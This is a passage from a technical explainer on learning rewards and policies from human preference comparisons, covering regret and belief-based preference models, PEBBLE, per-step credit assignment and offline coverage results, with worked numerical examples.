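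Swapping the two distributions gives the correct solution, 0.198, because minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p^*)$ is the same as maximising expected return minus the penalty for leaving the reference policy, which is the original RLHF objective. This divergence averages over the trajectories that the trained policy would produce, with crashes as frequent as the environment makes them. Calculating it requires a score for each outcome and either a model of the transitions or fresh runs. The DPO loss uses none of these.

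## What do people judge when they watch a segment?

In the shortcut example, DPO learned the wrong route when labellers judged how each run turned out and the right one when they judged the decision behind it. A reward model that adds up rewards over a segment requires labellers to consider only what happened in that segment. Which training method suits a set of labels therefore depends on what people judge when they compare two segments.

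### Three scores for the same walk

Suppose a robot in a long straight corridor loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, with no randomness and no discounting. A labeller compares two segments, each three steps long and starting five steps from the goal. In one, the robot walks towards the goal and ends two steps from it. In the other, it walks away and ends eight steps from it.

Christiano and colleagues, like most researchers since, assumed that people compare partial returns, so that a segment $\tau$ of $k$ steps scores $S_{\text{return}}(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}r(s_t,a_t)$. Both walks score −3, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts an even split. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use a similar pair of clips and suspect that most readers will favour the walk towards the goal. They propose that people judge how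 good the decisions were, and they score a segment by its summed optimal advantages:

$$S_{\text{adv}}(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}A^*(s_t,a_t)=\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\big[Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)\big].$$

From $d$ steps away, the best possible return is $-d$. A step towards the goal gives a reward of −1 and leaves $d-1$ steps to go, for a total return of $-d$, so its optimal advantage is 0. A step away also gives −1 but leaves $d+1$ steps to go, for a total of $-(d+2)$, so its optimal advantage is −2. The two segments score 0 and −6. At unit temperature, where the scores enter the formula unscaled, people should choose the walk towards the goal 99.75% of the time. Knox and colleagues call the negative of this score *regret*, and their proposal the regret preference model.

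Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, object that a labeller may not expect the agent to behave optimally. They replace the optimal policy with $\pi_b$, the policy that the labeller believes the agent will follow after training:

$$S_{\text{belief}}(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t).$$

If a labeller thinks the robot steps towards the goal only three times in four, they expect it to gain half a step per move on average and so to need $2d$ moves from $d$ steps away. A step towards the goal now has an advantage of +1, and a step away has an advantage of −3. The advantage can be positive because it compares a step with the robot's average choice, not its best one.

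| Model | Walk towards | Walk away | Predicted choice of the walk towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −3 | 50% |
| Optimal advantage | 0 | −6 | 99.75% |
| Belief-based, clumsy robot | 3 | −9 | 99.9994% |

A labeller who doubts the robot's ability has a stronger preference here, because a clumsy robot takes longer to recover lost progress. *SP3O* (2026) falls between partial return and optimal advantage. Its labeller looks beyond the end of the clip but only has to understand how the world responds to the policy under evaluation, not what optimal behaviour would be.

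### Looking ahead and allowing for luck

When transitions are deterministic, the values of the intermediate states cancel, as they did in the token-by-token derivation of DPO. What remains is

$$S_{\text{adv}}(\tau)=\underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}r(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{partial return}}+V^*(s_k)-V^*(s_0).$$

For the walk away from the goal, this is −3 − 8 + 5 = −6. The score is the partial return plus the change in the robot's prospects during the clip. Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car. One clip stops just before the car hits a brick wall. In the other, the car avoids a crash but scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher partial return because the car hasn't hit anything yet. The same problem affects any task with constant rewards until the end, such as chess or football. Mid-game clips of equal length have the same partial return, whether they show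 a brilliant move or a blunder.

When chance plays a part, the two sides of the equation can differ. The sum of optimal advantages leaves luck out, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins, whereas the right-hand side includes the win. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question. Someone who looks ahead but still gives credit for luck would judge by the right-hand side.

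Labels that reflect optimal advantage also contain more information than labels that reflect partial return. Suppose a gamble loses 10 half the time and otherwise wins some amount, and the alternative is a safe option worth 0. The gamble is worth taking if a win pays 11 but not if it pays 9. Labellers who always choose the higher partial return give the same labels in both cases, because they rank a win above the safe option and the safe option above a loss. Labellers who always choose the higher optimal advantage prefer the gamble at 11, even in a clip where it loses, and the safe option at 9. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited labels based on optimal advantage always identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, and that labels based on partial return sometimes do not.

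The extra information comes from the labellers, who have already worked out which option is better. That is plausible for a delivery van on a small map, but less plausible for tasks where people use RLHF because they can recognise a good result but don't know how to achieve it. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption weakens as labellers' expertise declines.

### What 50 people preferred in a delivery game

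Knox and colleagues tested which score describes people's preferences better by recruiting 143 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50, and both ended the episode. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road or $2 on brick. A coin was worth $1, and a roadblock cost an extra $1.

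After practising, each participant judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments on a 10 × 10 map. The researchers deliberately included many pairs for which partial return and optimal advantage give different rankings. They discarded data from 58 people who scored poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one at least once. That left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

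The researchers knew the true rewards, so they could compute both scores for every segment and check which better predicted people's choices. Predicting 50% every time gives an average loss of 0.693. On held-out preferences, the loss was 0.620 for partial return and 0.573 for optimal advantage. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 54% and 56% for the actual answers, so neither score predicts individual choices well. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because a tie counts as half a vote for each segment and so has a loss of at least 0.693 under any prediction.

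A more flexible formula gives separate weights to the value of the start state, the partial return and the value of the end state. Pure partial return has the weights 0, 1 and 0, and optimal advantage has −1, 1 and 1. The best fit to the human choices, scaled so that the largest weight is 1, was −0.53, 1 and 0.94, with a loss of 0.548. People counted almost the full value of the end state but subtracted only about half the value of the start state. Christiano and colleagues had told their Atari labellers to ignore how the agent got into its situation. The delivery study does not test whether such an instruction would reduce the weights on the start and end states to zero.

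Fitting a reward function under the optimal-advantage model takes more computation, because every change to the candidate rewards also changes the optimal values. Knox and colleagues avoided solving the task again after each change by preparing a collection of policies in advance and calculating how many coins, sheep and other rewarded features each policy would encounter from every state. They then estimated the optimal value using the best of these policies under the current rewards. Preparing the collection requires a model of the environment or enough experience in it, which is easy to get on a grid but much harder for a robot.

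With all the human data, both models led to near-optimal policies. When the researchers split the data into sets of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the optimal-advantage model led to near-optimal policies more often.

A far bigger gap appeared with only the first 1,437 preferences. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 an optimal one, the partial-return model scored −12.7 and the optimal-advantage model 0.999. In that part of the data, both segments in a pair always had the same number of moves before the episode ended, so the partial-return model could not learn from the labels whether an average move was good or bad. Its low score therefore does not show that people's choices were very far from partial return. The later data included segments that ended early, and removing those pairs brought the score back to −12.7. The optimal-advantage model does not have this problem, because adding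 a constant to every reward can change which actions are optimal, and therefore its predictions.

The study has other limits. Nothing in the delivery game was random, so the results cannot show whether people excuse bad outcomes caused by bad luck. The participants had also learned the rewards in dollars beforehand, while labellers in most RLHF projects have only their own sense of what is good.

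### A road along a cliff

Dandekar and colleagues illustrate the role of a labeller's beliefs with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A labeller who expects the car to drive perfectly prefers the cliff road. If the trained car drives imperfectly, it may go over the edge while copying the clip or afterwards.

Some made-up numbers show how this leads to a worse policy. Each step gives a reward of −1, the cliff road takes four steps and the inland road eight, and falling off the cliff gives a total of −100. The labeller sees two one-step clips, each showing only the turn onto one of the roads. For a perfect driver, the cliff road returns −4 and the inland road −8, so under the optimal-advantage model, the labeller chooses the cliff road 98.2% of the time. Suppose the trained car falls off the cliff in one attempt out of ten. The cliff road then returns 0.9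 × (−4) + 0.1 × (−100) = −13.6 on average, and a labeller who knew this would choose it only 0.4% of the time. Training on the optimistic labels sends the car along the cliff road, where its average return is −13.6 instead of the −8 it would get on the inland road.

Too much pessimism also leads to worse choices. The cliff road is better whenever the risk of falling is below about 4.2%, but a labeller who overestimates a safe car's risk sends it on the longer road.

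Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the one that produces the labels that train the best policy from a fixed set of pairs. If there are unlimited error-free labels and the agent can represent the optimal policy, the labeller should assume optimal behaviour. Otherwise, this may be the wrong assumption. They also bound the loss from a mistaken belief in a simple setting with one-step segments, error-free labels and a policy that stores a separate choice for each state. If the labeller's value for one action differs by $\delta$ from its value under the ideal belief, the trained policy loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in expected return, which is ten times the error when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

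They then ran simulations on a 7 × 7 grid with a goal worth +200 and two cliff cells worth −200. The agent sometimes moved at random, and a program labelled its trajectories according to a belief about how often it would do so. They trained the policies with contrastive preference learning, which learns a policy directly from the labels by assuming that they reflect advantages. The table gives the policies' average returns.

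| Labeller's belief about random moves | Agent: 0% | Agent: 10% | Agent: 30% | Agent: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

An accurate belief gave the best result at noise levels of 0%, 30% and 50%, although at 30% the lead was small and the confidence intervals overlapped. At 10%, assuming a perfect agent gave a better result. Performance also didn't fall steadily as the belief became less accurate. The agent with 50% random moves did worse when the labeller expected 10% than when the labeller expected none. The results support the claim that assuming a limited agent is perfect can hurt its performance, but they don't show that a slightly more accurate belief always helps.

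### Do videos of bad driving change people's choices?

The cliff example matters in practice only if people's beliefs about an agent affect their labels. Dandekar and colleagues tested whether they do with 259 participants and clips from the CARLA driving simulator. One group first watched a video of a car obeying the traffic laws and safely overtaking a slower vehicle. Another first watched a car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a control group saw no video beforehand.

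Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, and the two cars in each pair drove the same route for the same length of time. One car drove faster in a way that would be dangerous if done badly, and the other drove more cautiously. In one pair, for example, one car overtook a slow driver on a single-lane road while the other stayed behind.

After attention checks and random removals to equalise the groups, each group had 46 participants. The researchers averaged each participant's answers, using only those given with extremely high confidence. Participants who had seen the bad driving chose more cautiously than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta, which measures how often a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, minus the reverse, was 0.31. Leaving ties aside, this means that if one person were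 picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the bad driving would be more cautious about 66% of the time. Dandekar and colleagues classify this as a small effect. The control group did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

This is reasonable evidence that what people see of an agent affects their preferences. It is weaker evidence for the belief-based formula, which the researchers did not fit to the choices. A crash video might make people more careful about driving in general without changing their expectations of this car. To address this, the researchers asked participants which skills the car should learn and had GPT-4 rate the answers for safety. Ratings were lower in the group that had seen the crashes, but people who had only become more careful in general could have given the same answers. The confidence filter is another weakness, because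 the videos may have affected which answers people felt sure about.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about an agent's known limitations and showing them its current behaviour at intervals during training. The examples should be representative, because showing only successes would bias the labels towards the results the researchers wanted.

### Why methods that assume partial return still work

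*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why systems built on partial return perform as well as they do, even if people look beyond the end of a clip. Training fits a score for each step, $g(s,a)$, so that the sums of these scores predict people's choices. Researchers call $g$ a reward, but if the choices reflect optimal advantage, $g$ approximates the optimal advantage.

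In the corridor, $g$ would be 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards still walks to the goal, as it would with the true reward of −1 per step. This works in general when $g$ is exact. The best action in every state has an optimal advantage of 0 and worse actions have negative ones, so the highest total an agent can get from any state is 0, and it gets this only by always choosing optimal actions. The discount factor makes no difference, because no later reward can make up for a loss now.

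The agent also learns faster, since it finds out immediately whether each step was a mistake. In 100 simulated grids, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned advantages than with the true rewards. It didn't strictly need any experience, because picking the action with the highest $g$ in each state already gives the policy.

The trouble comes from errors in $g$, mainly in the constant that comparisons of equally long segments can't determine. Adding 1.5 to the score of every step in the corridor gives +1.5 for a step towards the goal and −0.5 for a step away, and leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. But an agent that maximises the total can now earn 1 point each time it steps forward and back, so it will do that forever without reaching the goal. An agent that picks the higher-scoring step each time still walks straight there.

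Knox and colleagues call any segment that starts and ends in the same state a loop. An agent that treats $g$ as a reward avoids finishing the task if any loop has a positive total $g$. If all loops have negative totals, it hurries to finish, even in tasks where carrying on is better. In 1,080 runs on small grids, treating $g$ as a reward performed differently from acting on $g$ directly 75 times, and this rule predicted which would do better in 73 of those. Adding segments that continue past the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for each extra step, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

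All the labels in these experiments came from a program that followed the optimal-advantage model exactly. The experiments show that the mistake can be fairly harmless, but they don't show that it explains the success of any particular system trained on human labels. Knox and colleagues warn against relying on partial return because an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing often remains.

Knox and colleagues also use the result to reinterpret the fine-tuning of chatbots. Standard RLHF treats each reply in a conversation as a separate bandit problem and optimises it as if the rest of the exchange did not matter. This amounts to setting the discount factor to 0, a choice they say nobody has justified. If labellers judge optimal advantage, a discount factor of 0 is correct, because the score already accounts for how the conversation could continue and the highest-scoring reply is the right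 one at every turn.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a headache, and the labeller compares a generic answer with a question about other symptoms. The question is worth little if the labeller judges replies by what they deliver immediately, but it may be the better reply if the labeller judges by optimal advantage, because it makes a good answer possible on the next turn. The training code is the same under both interpretations, so the success of chatbots cannot show which is correct. The interpretation would matter if someone wanted to add up the learned scores over a whole conversation or reuse them in a setting where users respond differently.

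### Complete responses to one prompt

Within a single reply, most of the difference between the models disappears. When transitions are deterministic, the split into a partial return and two state values holds for any policy. The start values cancel between two responses to the same prompt, as in the derivation of DPO, and the end values are zero if a reply counts as the end of the task. This leaves only the partial returns, whichever policy the labeller has in mind. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) gives the same three conditions for optimal advantage and partial return to agree.

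The corridor also shows this when the clips run to the end. A robot that starts five steps from the goal and walks directly there takes five steps. One that first walks three steps in the wrong direction needs eight more to reach the goal, for a total of 11. The partial returns are −5 and −11, and the summed optimal advantages are 0 and −6. The difference is 6 in both cases, so both models predict a 99.75% preference for the direct walk. The difference is still 6 if the labeller thinks the robot is clumsy, because both robots have already reached the goal and can't make any more mistakes.

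Researchers therefore cannot use comparisons of complete, self-contained answers to tell which of the three models people follow. They need clips with different starting points, unfinished tasks or an element of chance. A reply in the middle of a conversation is also unfinished in this sense, as with the question about the headache, and its score again depends on what the labeller expects the chatbot and the user to do next.

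## How can one label over many steps teach individual actions?

A labeller who compares two clips gives a single answer, but most reinforcement learning algorithms need a reward for every step. Systems for robots and games usually fit a reward for each step so that each clip's total predicts the labeller's answers, and then train a policy on those rewards.

### From clips to a policy

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, trained simulated robots this way, with a loop that runs as follows:

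1. The agent explores for 10,000 time steps without any labels, earning a bonus for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. People find the aimless clips of an untrained policy hard to judge.
2. The program cuts clips from the stored experience and sends the labeller the pairs for which the reward model's prediction is closest to 50%.
3. Three reward networks learn from all the answers so far, using the Bradley-Terry loss on summed rewards.
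4. The program goes back through all the stored experience and replaces the reward on every step with the new model's estimate.
5. The agent trains on the stored steps, acts in the environment and stores what happens. After a set interval, the loop returns to the labeller with new clips.

The relabelling in step 4 lets the agent reuse old experience. Lee and colleagues used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns $Q$ from single stored transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and a reward. The stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes, so step 4 updates them. Christiano and colleagues had avoided this problem by using algorithms that learn only from fresh experience. These work better with changing rewards but need far more interaction with the environment. In a test on a four-legged walking robot, relabelling improved performance substantially.

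The agents matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward in three simulated locomotion tasks, with 1,400 answers per task, and in six robot-arm tasks. But the answers came from a program that judged clips by the true reward, so they fitted the reward model's assumptions much better than human answers would.

Lee and colleagues also labelled some clips themselves. They taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 answers and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. Another robot, trained on a hand-written reward, had earned the maximum score by walking on only one of its two legs. With 200 human answers, it learned to use both. The labellers knew the system well, so these demonstrations are weak evidence of how many answers an ordinary labeller would need to give.

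### The same push for every step

The reward model has to work out which steps in a clip earned the labeller's approval. Let $p=\sigma(S^+-S^-)$ be the probability that the model currently gives to the labeller's choice, where $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the summed rewards of the preferred and rejected clips. The loss for the pair is $-\log p$, and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial r(s_t^+,a_t^+)}=-(1-p),\qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial r(s_t^-,a_t^-)}=1-p.$$

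Neither expression depends on $t$. Training therefore pushes the reward of every step in the preferred clip up by the same amount and the reward of every step in the rejected clip down by that amount. If the two clips have equal scores, the push is 0.5 per step. It falls to 0.12 if the model already puts the preferred clip 2 points ahead and rises to 0.88 if the model puts it 2 points behind. (If the sum discounts later rewards, the push shrinks with them.)

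It therefore takes more than one pair, with different combinations of steps, to tell a useful step from one that happened to be in the same clip. Suppose the water-carrying robot can move forward, wait or stop to beep, and the labeller cares only about progress. The reward model stores one number for each kind of step. Each number starts at 0 and changes by a tenth of the total push.

In the first pair, the preferred clip has two forward steps and a beep, and the rejected clip has three waits. The beep gets the same credit as each forward step. In the second pair, the preferred clip has two forward steps and a wait, and the rejected clip has a beep and two waits. The model already gives the preferred clip a 57% probability of being chosen, so the push is now 0.43.

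| | Forward | Beep | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first pair | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| After the second pair | 0.19 | 0.01 | −0.19 |

The beep has lost most of the credit it gained by accident, but it still scores higher than waiting, even though the labeller is indifferent between them. To correct this, the model needs more pairs in which beeps and waits change places.

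If the robot beeps only when it arrives at the table, no number of pairs of clips from that behaviour can show whether the labeller likes the beep or the arrival. The robot may learn to beep in the middle of the room. Collecting new clips during training helps because labellers will see beeps without arrivals and can reject them.

A neural network uses shared parameters for steps that look similar to it, instead of keeping a separate number for each kind of step. The label still pushes each step's output equally, but the rewards of similar steps rise and fall together. This lets the network learn from states that never recur exactly, but it also lets credit spread to steps that only look like good ones.

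Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that comparisons "do not uniquely identify the per-step reward function". They penalise large rewards and rewards that change sharply from one step to the next. Labellers also tick reasons for their choice, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path", which the model learns to predict. With 350 human comparisons, adding the learned reward to the task reward raised a simulated off-road robot's success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%. The test used only four obstacle layouts, and this comparison measures the human reward as a whole, so it does not separate the effects of the penalties and the reasons. The smoothness penalty also assumes that rewards change gradually. That suits keeping a safe distance from obstacles, but the penalty would spread the blame for a sudden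 spill over the harmless steps on either side.

### One score for a whole response

A language reward model gives the whole response one score, so the entire push of 0.5 goes to that score, and reward training doesn't have to divide it among the tokens. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) calls such a model an *outcome reward model* and calls a model that scores each step a *process reward model*. In these terms, the robot's reward model is a process reward model that learns from labels on whole clips.

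For language models, the problem of dividing credit arises again when the policy is trained. When DPO, or reinforcement learning that treats the response as one action, raises the log-probability of a response, it gives every token the same weight, including tokens that made no difference. Only variation across many responses can separate the tokens that matter from those that don't. For text, that variation is easy to get by sampling the same prompt repeatedly.

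Some researchers turn outcome labels into step scores by continuing a partial solution many times and checking how often the final answer is right. This estimates the $Q$ value of the latest step under the policy that generates the continuations. Jia and colleagues prove that adding up $Q$ values as if they were rewards can lead to a worse policy, but adding up the advantages of any policy cannot.

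Suppose one route to the goal takes a single step and earns 6, while another takes two steps, earning 0 and then 5. The $Q$ values are 6 for the first route and 5 at each step of the second, so their sums are 6 and 10, and an agent trained on these sums takes the worse route. If the policy behind the estimates picks either route half the time, the start is worth 5.5. The advantages then add up to +0.5 for the first route and −0.5 for the second, which preserves the true difference of 1 point. Adding up $Q$ values counts the same future reward again at every step, and subtracting the value of each state removes the repetition. Section 3's result that optimal advantages can replace rewards is a special case of this.

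### How long should a clip be?

Short clips make it easier to assign credit. At 20 steps per second, a one-second clip spreads one answer over 20 steps, and a five-second clip spreads it over 100. Short clips are also easier to judge. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) points out that a labeller has to remember two trajectories to give a single answer.

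A short clip may, however, end before the consequences of an action appear, as in the clip that ends just before the car hits the wall. A labeller who foresees the crash may reject the clip, but the reward model is then trained as if the labeller had judged only what happened during it.

Lee and colleagues showed human labellers one-second clips. In a separate test on the four-legged robot, the agent learned more from comparisons of longer segments than from comparisons of single steps, which they attributed to the extra context. A program supplied the labels in that test, so the result shows the benefit of longer segments but not the added difficulty for human labellers, who can get tired or forget the first clip.

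The Bradley-Terry formula also causes a problem with long clips. If one clip is better by an average of 0.1 points per step, the formula predicts that people will prefer it 88% of the time when the clips are 20 steps long and 99.995% of the time when they are 100 steps long. Human judgements may not become that much more reliable with length. If they don't, the model can fit them only by shrinking its rewards, so rewards fitted to long clips will be on a smaller scale than those fitted to short ones.

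Hwang and colleagues use ordinary comparisons but get more training data from each answer. If clip A beats clip B and clip B beats clip C, their program adds the label "A beats C" without asking anyone. Comparing each new clip with the best one so far yields about two labelled pairs per answer on average. The method assumes that people's preferences are consistent, and a mistaken answer can create further wrong labels.

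### When a step is good only because of what came before

Adding up rewards for separate steps assumes that a step is worth the same whatever happened earlier in the clip. Suppose the robot should check that the cup is full before it sets off. Leaving the kitchen is then good after a check and bad without one, even if the robot's position and speed are identical. Including "has checked the cup" in the state would solve the problem, but the designer would have to know in advance that the check mattered.

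*Preference Transformer* (2023) lets the reward depend on history. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reads the clip and gives it the score

$$S(\tau)=\sum_t w_t(\tau)\,r_t(s_0,a_0,\ldots,s_t,a_t).$$

The reward $r_t$ can use everything up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ can use the whole clip. The push on a step's reward is now $(1-p)\,w_t$, so a step with a large weight gets more credit. Using real human preferences, the method solved a range of control tasks on which earlier approaches failed, and its weights identified critical events in the trajectories.

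However, the weights come from the same labels as the rewards, so if two events always occur together, the network can put the weight on either one. The policy also needs the relevant history, because it can't choose differently after a check if it has no record of it.

Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, depart further from the standard method. They note that labellers disagree about a quarter of the time and that earlier work found error rates of only 10% do significant damage. Their method, SARA, splits the pairs into a preferred set and a rejected set. A transformer learns to turn each set into a list of numbers, making the two lists as different as possible. During policy training, the reward at each step measures how closely the trajectory so far resembles the preferred set.

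Rajaram and colleagues recently tested SARA in simulated control, using a fixed set of human labels to which they added errors. SARA's returns stayed stable as the error rate rose from 0% to 20%, while some competing methods lost up to 73% of their performance on particular datasets. At 40%, every method performed worse. Across 24 combinations of task and error rate, SARA's advantage over each competitor was statistically significant, although some competitors did better on particular datasets when there were few errors.

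Splitting the pairs discards information. A clumsy walk that beat a fall goes into the preferred set, while a good walk that lost to an excellent one goes into the rejected set. SARA's results suggest this loss can be worth accepting when many labels are wrong. SARA also collects no new labels as the policy improves, so it doesn't replace PEBBLE's full loop.

### Can comparisons replace rewards?

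These experiments don't settle whether learning from comparisons is harder in principle than learning from rewards. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show that it often isn't much harder if the learner can run its own trajectories and have them compared. They put a program between the labeller and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The program keeps every candidate reward function that fits the labeller's answers so far. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory, the program checks whether the candidates roughly agree on how much better or worse it is than a fixed baseline trajectory. If they do, the program returns that difference. If they don't, it has the labeller compare the two trajectories repeatedly, estimates the difference from how often each one wins, and discards the candidates that don't fit the estimate.

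The algorithm then needs no more interaction with the environment than it would with true rewards. The number of questions depends on how complicated the reward function might be, and doesn't grow with the amount of experience the algorithm uses. The proof makes four assumptions:

- The true reward function is among the candidates.
- The researchers know the formula that turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference.
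- That probability changes at a rate of at least $\alpha$ across the whole range of possible differences.
- The reinforcement learning algorithm tolerates small errors in its rewards.

Labellers who always choose the higher return break the third assumption. Their answers show which of two trajectories is better but not by how much, as in the earlier example of a gamble that might pay 9 or 11. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can then be impossible to identify. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\alpha$ is positive but can be tiny. With 10 steps worth between 0 and 1 each, it is about 0.000045 at the edge of the range. The bound on the number of questions contains $1/\alpha^2$, which is then about 485 million. Real tasks may need far fewer questions, but the guarantee has little practical use for long trajectories with widely varying returns.

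The result also doesn't explain how to divide one label among many steps. Wang and colleagues have the labeller compare the immediate rewards of single steps so that they can use standard algorithms, which require a reward at every step. For comparisons of whole trajectories, they use an algorithm that can learn from one number per trajectory.

### Two routes that hide the answer

The learner has less control if it must work from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. It then matters how well the recordings cover the behaviour of the policy it is trying to learn. Two standard measures of coverage are

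$$C_{\mathrm{step}}=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mathrm{data}}(s,a)},\qquad C_{\mathrm{traj}}=\max_{\tau}\frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{d^{\mathrm{data}}(\tau)}.$$

Each $d$ is a probability, either of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ or of producing the whole trajectory $\tau$. A larger ratio means worse coverage. If the target policy always takes an action that the recorded policy takes half the time, $C_{\mathrm{step}}$ is 2. Over 20 such choices, the recorded policy produces the whole target trajectory about once in a million runs, so $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$ is about a million.

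Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that good step coverage is not always enough. A version of their counterexample has a robot pass two junctions, turning left or right at each. In one possible world, each left turn earns 1 point and right turns earn nothing. In the other world, the rewards are reversed. The recordings contain only two of the four routes:

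| Route | Share of recordings | Return if left turns pay | Return if right turns pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Right, left | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Left, left | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| Right, right | 0% | 0 | 2 |

Both recorded routes return 1 in either world, so labellers split evenly between them, and even unlimited labels cannot show which world is real. Each turn at each junction appears in half the recordings, so $C_{\mathrm{step}}$ is 2. But the best route never appears, so $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$ is infinite. Any policy the learner chooses falls at least 1 point short of the best return in one of the two worlds.

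Zhan and colleagues also give an algorithm that works when the recordings do cover the target policy's trajectories. It keeps every reward function that fits the labels nearly as well as the best-fitting one. It then picks the policy that improves most on a reference, such as the recorded behaviour, when each policy is judged by the reward function least favourable to it. In the worst case, the number of comparisons it needs grows with $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$, but it can need far fewer if the reward has a simple form, such as a weighted sum of a few features. If labellers instead compare two actions in the same state and judge them by optimal advantage, the recordings only need to cover states and actions, under an extra assumption about how often the best action is only slightly better than another.

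### Why step coverage can still be enough

Jia and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They fit a reward for each step to the total rewards of $n$ recorded trajectories and show that, with high probability, the error in the estimated return of any policy $\pi$ is at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{step}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The bound contains no $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$. Having a label only for the whole trajectory therefore costs some extra data as trajectories get longer, but the cost doesn't explode. They extend the result to Bradley-Terry comparisons and to DPO.

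The two results are compatible because they assume different things about where the recordings come from. Zhan and colleagues' counterexample allows any mixture of recordings. Jia and colleagues assume that a single Markov policy, whose choice depends only on the current state, produced them all. If such a policy turns left half the time at each junction, it takes all four routes equally often. Half the recordings then have a return of 2 or 0, and a learner can tell from the labels which turn earns reward.

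Suppose right turns earn 1 point and left turns earn none, but the learner believes the reverse. It then overestimates each left turn by 1 point and underestimates each right turn by 1 point. In the counterexample, every recording contains one of each, so the errors always cancel. With a Markov policy, the two turns are independent, so the errors can't cancel every time. Seeing total rewards instead of comparisons doesn't explain the difference, because in the counterexample the total is 1 whichever turn earns the point.

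If the state at the second junction included the first turn, turning left after a left turn would be a separate state-action pair. The recordings would never contain that pair, so $C_{\mathrm{step}}$ would be infinite too. Jia and colleagues' bound would then give no guarantee, which is consistent with the counterexample.

Jia and colleagues also assume that the return is a sum of step rewards, a form that *Preference Transformer*'s weighted scores need not have. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a guarantee for preference data that requires step coverage only for the best policy. It also warns that learning from whole-trajectory labels may be statistically intractable when the goal is a non-linear function of the trajectory.

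Datasets often pool trajectories from several policies, which can break the Markov assumption even if each policy satisfies it. Pooling recordings of a robot that always turns left and then right with recordings of another that always turns right and then left produces exactly the data in the counterexample. PEBBLE's stored experience is also a mixture, because it comes from successive versions of the policy, but PEBBLE keeps collecting new clips. If the agent has wrongly learned that left turns earn reward, it will turn left twice, and a comparison with an older route will provide evidence against that error.

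Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, account for this kind of uncertainty when choosing new trajectories. Their algorithm starts from recorded comparisons and keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and transitions. In each round, it draws two guesses from the distribution, finds the best policy for each, runs both policies and asks the labeller to compare the results. At the two junctions, left turns may be rewarded under one guess and right turns under the other. The robot then runs both left-left and right-right for the labeller to compare, and each answer is right 88% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. The recorded pairs would never have shown which turns are rewarded. The algorithm did better than existing methods on simulated control and image-generation benchmarks, although its theory covers only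 finite sets of states and actions.

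## Does it matter which policy produced the behaviour?

A recorded clip doesn't always show which policy produced it. One dataset may mix clips from an expert, a half-trained robot and an early version that mostly fell over. The source doesn't matter when a reward model scores outcomes, because a full cup on the table is worth the same whoever carried it. It matters more when labels describe the quality of decisions, because how good a decision is depends on what happens next, which depends on which policy is acting.

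### Learning a policy from advantages

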